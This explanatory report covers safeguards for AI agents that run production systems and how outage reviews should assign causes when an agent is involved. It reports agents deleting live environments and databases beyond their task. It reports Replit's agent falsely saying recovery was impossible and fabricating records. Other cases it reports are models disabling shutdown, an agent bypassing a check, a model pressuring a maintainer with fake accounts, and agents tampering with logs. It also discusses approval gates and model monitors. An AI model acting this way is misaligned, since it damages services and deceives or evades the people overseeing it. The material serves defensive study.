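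Hochstein warned about on-call agents in reply to Tane. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about the complex one that they can't. In his scenario, the agents try a repair that makes things worse, then try another. By the time an engineer joins, the original fault is mixed with the effects of the failed repairs. The agents may still be making changes, and Hochstein can imagine engineers having to fight them.

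He also does not expect better models to remove the danger. He cites Ashby's law, which holds that a control system must be more complex to handle more conditions. An agent that can deal with almost any incident will therefore be hard for people to predict. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), also warns that an agent can build further actions on its first mistake.

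These are forecasts, but some evidence supports them. Conventional automation prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025 by taking working equipment out of service, and agents in *SREGym* often pursued the wrong fault.

Hochstein and Tane disagree less than they seem to. Tane wants an investigation to end in a pull request, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject, though his design also allows automated fixes. Hochstein's scenario needs an agent with permission to change the live system unattended, because an agent that can only propose a fix can't make an outage worse while everyone is asleep.

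Google has given an agent some of that permission. Its AI Operator handles minor incidents alone but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If the alert persists after a repair, it investigates again and looks for another remedy, the loop that Hochstein fears. For protection, a separate program checks every action, and engineers can pause all the agents at once with a "red button". Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that is also used as first responder, but for failures in the system that builds and tests the company's code, where a mistake is less likely to reach customers.

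### How agents differ from people

The case for stricter rules rests on five claimed differences, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Agents work faster than people. If an engineer takes two minutes to change each machine and somebody notices a mistake after ten minutes, five machines have the fault. An agent that takes five seconds per machine would have changed 120 in that time. But speed matters only for work done step by step. A single command can delete an environment no matter how slowly someone typed it, and ordinary scripts are faster than agents. Speed therefore justifies a limit on how quickly anyone, human or agent, can change machines, though people would rarely reach it.

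The number of changes has also grown, as DX's figures show, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineering organisations hope to quadruple the number they make. Most of the growth so far has come from people working with AI tools, so a rule covering only agents acting alone would miss most of it.

The concern about inherited permissions has the best support from actual cases. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and Replit's agent had credentials for the live database. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had switched off approvals because the prompts slowed them down, and whose agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables while debugging. Both tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so no data was lost, but nothing in the set-up would have protected a critical table. The developers had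 the same permissions, so the weakness applied to them too. The difference may be that an agent is more likely to use a permission its owner has never used.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten engineers each look after one region, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading an instruction and taking the region down. The chance of losing all ten regions is negligible. If ten copies of a model had the same error rate but always made the same choice, there would be a 1% chance of losing every region at once. The expected number of failures would be the same, but spare regions would no longer protect the service.

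Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model can act differently from one run to the next. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, hazards that made one model fail tended to make others fail too. This suggests that the models share weaknesses, but the study did not test people, who might fail on the same hazards.

The evidence that agents don't know a team's unwritten rules is mostly indirect. Agents did worse than people at refactoring and chores, but no study has shown that missing knowledge was the reason. New employees don't know these rules either, and companies usually restrict their access for a while. The SaaStr deletion is not an example of missing knowledge, because the user had stated the rule many times. For such cases, a company needs a control that works even when the agent disregards its instructions.

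### Permissions, deletions and speed limits

Few studies in this field examine live systems. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified 1,003 studies of reliability and scalability by test method, and only 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. Much of the case for the safeguards below therefore comes from test systems or from reasoning about past failures.

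Permissions can limit both what an agent can do and when it can do it. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary write access for a specific task, and a further check before any command that alters a database's structure. If an agent needs write access for 15 minutes a day, a temporary credential removes about 99% of the time in which it could do damage, but it doesn't prevent a mistake during those 15 minutes. Kiro was working on the cost tool when it deleted the tool's environment, so an expiry time might not have helped, but a role without permission to delete would have.

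A sandbox goes further by isolating an agent's tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The best evidence for this separation is that, in a reconstruction of the Replit incident, agents wiped live records only when the tests shared the live database.

Protected deletion makes deletions reversible. For example, when the reliability agent Stratus asks to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that needs to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes the folder, which holds the database's only usable restore points. Moving the folder to another volume would have freed the same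 space and kept the restore points.

Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping recovery data where the same failure can't affect it, and notes that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't take away its ability to act. PocketOS lost its database and its backups in the same call. A company can avoid this by keeping copies under a separate account whose credentials appear nowhere in the agent's files. Even then, restoring from an hourly backup loses half an hour of data on average.

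Rate limits cap how much anyone can change in a given time. Some of the strongest evidence from live systems supports them. The rate of serious incidents in Google's data-centre networks fell sharply during a period when Google introduced such limits, although other improvements may have contributed and agents did not carry out the operations. A limit on agents has to cover the whole group, because 50 agents that may each restart two machines an hour can together restart 100 an hour.

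### Human approval

Asking a person before each risky action is a safeguard only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%.

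A controlled test gives better evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check by a model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though part of the drop could arise because people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

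Adding the testers' check to the model's would have helped little. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the model missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a new default setting. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so engineers responsible for a live service might do better. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

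Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. They probably reject many of these plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. A company could therefore ask for approval of whole plans and of the few irreversible commands, and let the agent run the rest without approval.

It also has to ensure that a rejection stops the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from a gate, which blocks the rejected action.

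Both Jarmak and Google would relax approval gradually. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, so that an agent isn't allowed to change databases just because it has restarted programs successfully. This takes more evidence than a team might expect. After 300 restarts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such restarts. Large companies can collect that many, but a small one may never do so for rarer actions.

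### Amazon's rules after March 2026

Reports conflict on what Amazon changed after its store outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes in its headline a rule specific to AI. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

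Amazon seems to have tightened its process. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on an internal note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most critical parts of the store. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day period with more human and procedural checks.

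These accounts are compatible if the extra checks depend on which system a change affects and apply whether or not AI helped to write it. Amazon's approach would then be closer to rules based on potential damage than to rules for agents. AI was probably still part of the motive, because Treadwell also wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. None of the accounts compares failures before and after the reset, so they don't show whether the extra checks worked.

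AWS separately introduced peer review after the Cost Explorer outage, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If it covers only engineers who request access, an agent using an approved engineer's account could still act without a second person reviewing the command. A senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the resulting outages small but foreseeable.

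### Checks by other models

Because people tire, some companies have a second model check each action. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs and delete running training jobs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the check may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or the model doesn't know enough about the system. The agent being checked is also likely to go wrong under those conditions.

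He and Yu use a panel of models instead. An agent submits its proposed change with the evidence it relied on, and several models from different families vote on it. Each has read-only access and a role such as security auditor or database administrator. Some can veto a change, and riskier changes need stronger agreement. On test scenarios such as opening a database to the public internet, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds.

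A panel of models is more useful when its members make different mistakes. If three models each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes and their errors are independent, all three will approve only about 0.6% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel will approve 18.5%, no fewer than one model would. He and Yu therefore assume that models from one family fail together unless evidence shows otherwise.

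He and Yu designed the panel themselves, and the 0.3% excludes scenarios they considered ambiguous, which are probably the hardest to judge. A company would also need to know how many good changes the panel blocks, because a panel that rejected everything would approve no unsafe changes.

### Undoing failed repairs

An undo rule accepts that some repairs will fail and tries to make failure cheap. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built one into Stratus. The agent gives the system a severity score:

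severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, Stratus records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. Stratus keeps the repair if the score is the same or lower. If the score is higher, a separate program reverses the commands, starting with the latest. No completed repair can therefore leave the score worse than it was at the start. The agent may use only reversible commands.

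In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity score starts at 15. The agent stops a program, which raises the score to 24, then installs a faulty version, which raises it to 30. Undoing both steps brings it back to 15. Customers would still have had worse service in the meantime, so the rule limits how long a bad repair lasts but not how bad it gets.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o. Stratus solved nine when it could undo a failed repair and try again, three when it could try again without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Undoing failed repairs seems to have mattered more than retrying, perhaps because each failed repair left in place made the problem harder to fix.

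Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the undo rule may help less with newer models. In *SREGym*, Stratus restored the service only slightly more often than Claude Code did with the same model. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

The rule can also fail when the score doesn't reflect the health of the service. With equal weights, a system with five alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine scores 8. A repair that clears three alerts but disables two more machines lowers the score to 7, so Stratus would keep it even though the service now has less capacity. If traffic increases during a good repair, the score may rise and the agent will undo the repair.

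The guarantee also holds only while nobody else is changing the system. If an engineer adjusts the same settings during a repair, the undo could erase the engineer's work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some effects outside the system can't simply be reversed. A version for live use would need to block or detect other changes. This is hardest during a large outage, when several people are trying to help.

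Undo rules address part of Hochstein's scenario. An engineer who joined late would find the original fault without changes left over from several failed repairs. The rules would not help if the agent's idea of a healthy system were wrong.

### How the Kiro team divides the work

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro has avoided most of these risks by letting its on-call agent investigate but not decide. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read the report and made the decision in one sentence.

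Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates. In an investigation of 200 calls, about 194 would be reads and six would be something else. An engineer who had to approve every call would reach 50 prompts a quarter of the way through, and Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after that many prompts. If only the six other calls needed approval, the engineer would have few enough requests to read each one properly.

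The team uses several of the other safeguards too. When a judgement is unclear, the agent asks models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. A shared record ensures that ten agents investigating the same incident file a single request for help. Engineers have also written 107 playbooks, which the agent consults as needed, covering much of what a newcomer would have to learn from colleagues.

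The team stores each correction once and gives it to every later session, so a wrong correction would affect them all. Somarouthu reports that the program that saves these corrections once accepted whatever text was waiting. For the same reason, it is sensible that engineers review new playbooks as they would review code.

Read-only access does not remove all danger. In *InfraBench*, agents lost data just by opening a database, and an engineer who trusts an agent's wrong diagnosis may make a harmful change. Somarouthu, who works on the product, describes successful investigations but gives no error rate, so the account shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliably. Papapanagiotou and colleagues measured the benefit of similar help at Google. They compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause, and found that the hypothesis cut the average time to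 end the harm by 10% without the agent touching the live system.

### Which safeguards people need too

Almost all of these safeguards would also have prevented or limited outages that people caused. The Google engineer who sent a faulty setting to every system on a Friday needed a limit on how far one change could spread, just as an agent would. Agents mainly require some adjustments:

| Safeguard | Use for people's changes | Adjustment for agents |
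|---|---|---|
| Narrow, temporary permissions | limit slips and the damage from stolen passwords | a separate identity, with no access to the developer's credentials |
| Protected deletion and separate backups | make most mistaken deletions recoverable | no way for the agent to shorten the delay or reach the backups |
| Rate limits | slow the spread of a bad change | one limit for all agents together, and a way to stop them all |
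| Human approval | gives a second opinion on rare, risky actions | few requests, each for a plan or an irreversible step |
| Checks by models | can examine an engineer's command before it runs | checkers from a different model family |
| Undo rules | reverse a repair that made things worse | a maximum number of attempts before the agent pages someone |

Requiring each agent to have its own account is the clearest case of a rule that agents need and people don't, since engineers already have their own accounts. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the company can't revoke the agent's access during an outage without also locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage.

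Where a company enforces these rules matters as much as whom they cover. Developers often switch off controls that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A limit built into the database or the hosting service still applies in those sessions and when an engineer pastes in the agent's command by hand, so the company doesn't have to work out whether the agent or the engineer wrote it.

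## How a review should assign causes when an agent was involved

A company uses its outage review to decide which safeguards to add. If the only cause listed is that the AI agent deleted a system, the company may replace the agent and give the new one the same permissions. It may respond to a finding of only "user error" by retraining an engineer, and learn nothing about the agent, which could delete the same system again.

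### Why reviews look past human error

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells reviewers to assume that the people involved were intelligent, meant well and made the best choices they could with the information they had. A company can't "fix" its people, so it has to fix the conditions they work in, for example by making important information easier to find or checking commands automatically.

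John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that reviews should avoid blame because engineers who expect punishment leave out details the review needs. The engineer who typed a destructive command may be the only person who knows why it looked safe.

Safety researchers also object that "human error" explains very little. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, wrote that a well-defended system fails only when several faults combine, so naming one of them as the root cause is arbitrary. He also warned that knowing how an accident ended makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) treats an error as the start of an investigation into why the action made sense to the person who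 took it. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes accidents as failures of control, in which the limits that should have kept a system safe were missing or did not work.

In the checkout example, a review that blamed the engineer for choosing a 200-millisecond timeout might end with a training course. Reviewers who asked why the timeout had looked safe would find that it was based on response times from a quiet morning, and if they also asked which limits were missing, they would find that checkout could retry indefinitely. Capping retries would help on the next slow evening, whether an engineer or an agent had chosen the timeout.

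### Which of these reasons apply to agents

The review still has to be blameless towards the engineers who set the agent's permissions and approved its plan. If they fear for their jobs, they may not mention that they approved a prompt without reading it. A promise not to punish the agent won't make its account more complete, because it has no job to lose.

Hindsight misleads reviewers just as much when an agent was involved. Suppose an agent has deleted and recreated 500 faulty test environments without trouble, and the next one turns out to serve customers. A reviewer who reads only the last run will think the agent was reckless. The earlier runs suggest that the repair was routine and that nothing had marked this environment as live.

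The label "AI error" can end a review too early, just as "human error" can. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the circumstances mattered far more than which of five recent models was used.

Google's point that you can't "fix" people applies less to agents. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions or change its model, and every later session will use the new version. A review can therefore reasonably try to fix the agent's behaviour, as long as it also looks at the conditions that contributed to the outage.

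Reviewers also can't assume that an agent meant well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI behaviour, distinguishes mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to avoid oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

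The essay lists ten alarming results that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, although they had been instructed to allow shutdown. They stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. These cases were chosen to support the essay's point, so they don't show how often an alarming action is innocent.

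### Three kinds of factor and the records they need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organisation's decisions down to an individual's slip. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
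| System factors | training, standing instructions from the developer, and the software that connects the model to its tools | documentation, change logs and logs from each component |
| Contextual factors | the task, the tools and the information available | the user's request, material the agent read, and each tool's permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | the model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

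Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person. Suppose an agent had set the shop's timeout. It might have overlooked the evening response times, which would be a failure of observation. It might have read them but not realised that checkout would retry, which would be a failure of understanding. If it knew about the retries and still chose 200 milliseconds over a safer option, the failure was in the decision. If it chose 400 but typed 200, the failure was in the action. Customers would see the same outage in all four cases, but the company would need a different repair for each.

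The framework treats cognitive errors as the last step in a causal chain that starts with system and contextual factors. System factors can be hard to find, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows. The update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused this in combination. A change log would help a reviewer see that the behaviour began with the update, but not which of the changes contributed to it.

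Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A review should include the misconfiguration as a clear contextual factor, and also consider whether the models should have noticed that the systems were real.

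Cognitive errors are the hardest to document. Of the 18 kinds of record that Ezell and colleagues list, only five help to identify these errors, and two of those, the system's exact configuration and access to the model, are useful mainly for reproducing the incident. Without the agent's written reasoning, a reviewer may know what the agent could see and what it did, but have to guess how the first led to the second.

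These records can disappear before anyone needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for none to be stored. A company that discovers after six weeks that an agent deleted a folder could find the session log gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period for agents with risky tools, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Because logs can contain private data, they suggest putting redacted versions in the report and giving investigators the full ones on request.

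Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but do not test whether two reviewers using it would reach the same causes. They acknowledge that its categories overlap. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a guide whose maintainer is named only as ESI, criticises the framework for not covering agents that pursue their own goals and for not showing how to weigh competing explanations. These gaps matter most when a reviewer must decide whether a deletion was a mistake.

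### How well software finds the step that failed

An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, so companies would like software to find the one that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well software can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

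*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having a model infer why each suspicious step happened, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47.46% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.31% of those from human-designed systems, whose logs were longer. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. At 29%, though, a reviewer who accepted the software's first choice would start from the wrong step about seven times in ten, so the results are more useful as a list of steps to check than as a conclusion.

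Even with better models, the log of an agent's run would contain only what happened during the run. If an administrator gave the agent too much access three months earlier, or nobody made a backup, no step in the log will show it. Searching for one decisive step also assumes that the outage had a single root cause, an idea Cook rejected.

Even finding the incidents can be difficult. Anthropic first had an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during a security test, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Running a simple filter over every transcript and then reviewing the matches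 was safer than letting an agent decide where to look.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

AI Investigations advises against starting by asking an agent why it deleted something, because the question adds new text to the session that holds the evidence. It calls an agent's statements about itself "artifacts, not testimony", meaning that they should be examined as outputs alongside the logs, not treated as a witness's account.

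An agent's false report can also hide a way to recover. According to AI Investigations, Replit's agent said rolling back the deleted database was impossible when it was not. The agent had also fabricated records, so the reviewers could not trust the data it left behind.

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it may not match the process that produced the action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered this problem in July 2026 after asking Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected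 real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

AISI then ran simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

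A reviewer might conclude from the model's reasoning alone that it had made an honest mistake about what was real, or from its answers to direct questions alone that it understood the harm. Neither the reasoning nor the answers reliably predicted what the model would do. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 showed the problems most strongly.

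Reviewers also have to preserve the session, which usually means not shutting the agent down immediately. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing the process only if those steps fail. Without credentials, the agent can do little further damage, and its session remains available for study. According to the guide, no standard exists for preserving a session's state, so each company has to decide in advance what to save.

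### What a replay can add

Reviewers can put an agent back in the same situation many times, which they can't do with a person, who would remember the outage. They restore the instructions, files and tools as they were, run the agent on a harmless copy of the system and count how often it repeats the action. Then they change one condition and count again.

Suppose an agent deletes an environment in 8 of 20 replays, but in none of 20 once the reviewers add a label saying that the environment serves customers. The missing label was then very likely a contributing factor. But with only 20 runs, the true deletion rate with the label could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, so the company should add the label and also remove the agent's permission to delete.

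A replay that doesn't repeat the action proves less, because 20 runs will usually miss a choice that the agent makes only rarely.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how replays can also test explanations. An agent based on the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a program and then save a file. The program already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the agent got around the check instead of fixing the errors, which its instructions did not allow. The investigators tested three explanations:

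- If the agent was avoiding work, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that somebody else in the same position ought to leave the errors alone. It never did.
- If it was trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review of its work more often after bypassing the check. It did not.

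The investigators concluded that the agent was avoiding work, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the last test could have failed for other reasons, for example because the agent recognised it as a test. An operations team could use the same method to find out whether an agent deletes environments because repairing them takes more steps.

A replay needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files from the time of the incident. Live services outside the company are harder to restore, and the essay suggests having a language model imitate their replies. This adds another source of error, because the imitation might omit the message that misled the agent.

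Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a replay as a simulation. AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people.

Getting access to the model can be the biggest obstacle to finding the cause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants AI companies to let independent researchers run the models involved in serious incidents, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

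METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face was much smaller. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the report. They concentrated on one week of activity. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Some of their efforts to cheat on the test included attempts to tamper with logs.

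The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could study what the agents had done, but not test whether the model would act the same way under other conditions. A company that buys its models has even less control, since the supplier may retire a version at any time. It should therefore run its replays early. It should also store logs where its agents can't edit them.

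### The dispute over Cost Explorer

Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage agree on most facts but name different causes. The *Financial Times* traced it to Kiro's decision to delete and recreate the environment, while Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) adds that Amazon called the agent's involvement coincidental and said its AI tools were no more prone to mistakes than people.

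Amazon has an interest in this explanation because it sells such tools to AWS customers, as GeekWire points out. The *Financial Times* relied on anonymous employees, four of whom described the outage. But Amazon has not denied that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's original story included Amazon's "user error" explanation. The dispute over a second outage is also narrower than it first seemed, because an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

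A review could avoid choosing between the two labels by taking each factor in turn and asking whether changing it alone would have prevented the outage:

| Factor | Would changing it alone have prevented the outage? | What the public record leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: deletion of the live environment | yes | whether anything marked it as live |
| Agent's decision to delete and recreate | yes, on that occasion | Kiro's full instructions, what it had read and which other repairs it considered |
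| Permissions that allowed the deletion | probably, unless Kiro or the engineer could obtain wider access | who set up the role, when, and who else had it |
| Missing check by a second person | only if that person saw the danger | whether Kiro asked for approval and what the request said |
| Recovery that took 13 hours | no, but it would have been shorter | what took so long |

The table allows for both explanations. Kiro's decision and the permissions were probably both necessary for the outage, so "AI error" and "user error" each describe part of what happened. "User error" is also vague, because the user might be the engineer who worked with Kiro or an administrator who had set up the role long before. The company would have to change different things in each case.

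Accounts of the missing check conflict. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that it added mandatory peer review only after the outage. Perhaps a two-person rule existed and the engineer's permissions bypassed it, or perhaps no such rule covered this kind of access. Amazon needed to close a gap in the rule in the first case and create a rule in the second.

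Amazon's point that any tool or manual action could have caused the outage supports changing the permissions, but it doesn't show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence. Suppose engineers with the same role would delete the environment in 1 of every 10,000 similar repairs, and Kiro would in 1 of every 100. Removing the permission would prevent the deletion whoever did the repair, but giving the job to Kiro would have raised the risk a hundredfold. If the two rates were equal, Amazon would be right to call Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

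Amazon could estimate Kiro's rate with replays, because it presumably has the instructions, the logs and the model. It could estimate the engineers' rate from records of similar repairs, or by giving volunteers the same task on a copy of the system. It has published neither estimate. Until it does, the evidence best supports fixing the permissions, and how much Kiro added to the risk remains unknown.

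The recovery deserves as much attention as the deletion. If Amazon had been able to restore the environment in 30 minutes, the outage would have been 96% shorter, whatever the cause. People arguing publicly over who was to blame have largely ignored this.

### What the review form should record

Ordinary postmortem templates already have places for the trigger, the contributing factors and the repairs. An incident that involves an agent needs six more fields. The right-hand column shows how a team might fill them in if an agent had set the shop's timeout:

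| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | whether it wrote, advised on or executed the change | executed it on the live system |
| Model version | the exact model and settings, and the version of the software around it | both versions recorded; neither had changed recently |
| Instructions | the request, any standing rules, and anything lost when a long conversation was condensed | "shorten the wait at checkout"; no mention of evening traffic |
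| Permissions | what the agent could change, compared with what the task required | could change every checkout setting; needed one |
| Approvals | who approved the change, what they saw, and whether a refusal would have stopped it | none required |
| Replay | how often the agent repeats the action, and which changes in conditions prevent it | chose 200 milliseconds or less in 14 of 20 runs, but in 1 of 20 when given the evening response times |

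In this example, the replay suggests giving the agent better data, and the permissions field suggests narrowing its access. Neither change would limit checkout's retries, so the team still needs the ordinary list of contributing factors. Reviewers should be able to enter "unknown" in every field. If they have to choose a cause for each incident, they will tend to write "AI error" or "user error" when the logs are missing, and people who later count the causes will treat those guesses as findings.

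A good review achieves little if nobody carries out its recommendations. Pope and Sillito (2026) studied what engineers changed after incidents between 2015 and 2025 at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. They compared tasks and code changes that came out of incident reports with a random sample of other work. Of the 1,495 code changes that followed incidents, 53.6% were made in the server configuration repository, compared with 11.6% of other changes. Only 6.0% were made to the wiki software's main code. Most of the server changes were small, with a median of six lines, and many adjusted monitoring, alerts or logs.

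These changes are what we would expect from blameless review, because they mainly alter the conditions in which software and people work. The incidents did not specifically involve agents, so the pattern might not carry over. If it does, most repairs after an agent's mistake will change the permissions, alerts and settings around the agent, and only a few will change the agent itself. Pope and Sillito did not measure whether the changes prevented later incidents.

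The repairs were also slow. The median task that followed an incident took 68 days to close, compared with 29 days for other tasks, even though engineers generally gave the incident tasks higher priority. Some needed further investigation, and others were forgotten in the backlog because they had no clear owner. In 68 days, an agent that handles 50 jobs a day would complete another 3,400 under the conditions that led to the outage. A company should therefore remove the misused permission on the day of the incident and restore it only once the permanent repair is in place.
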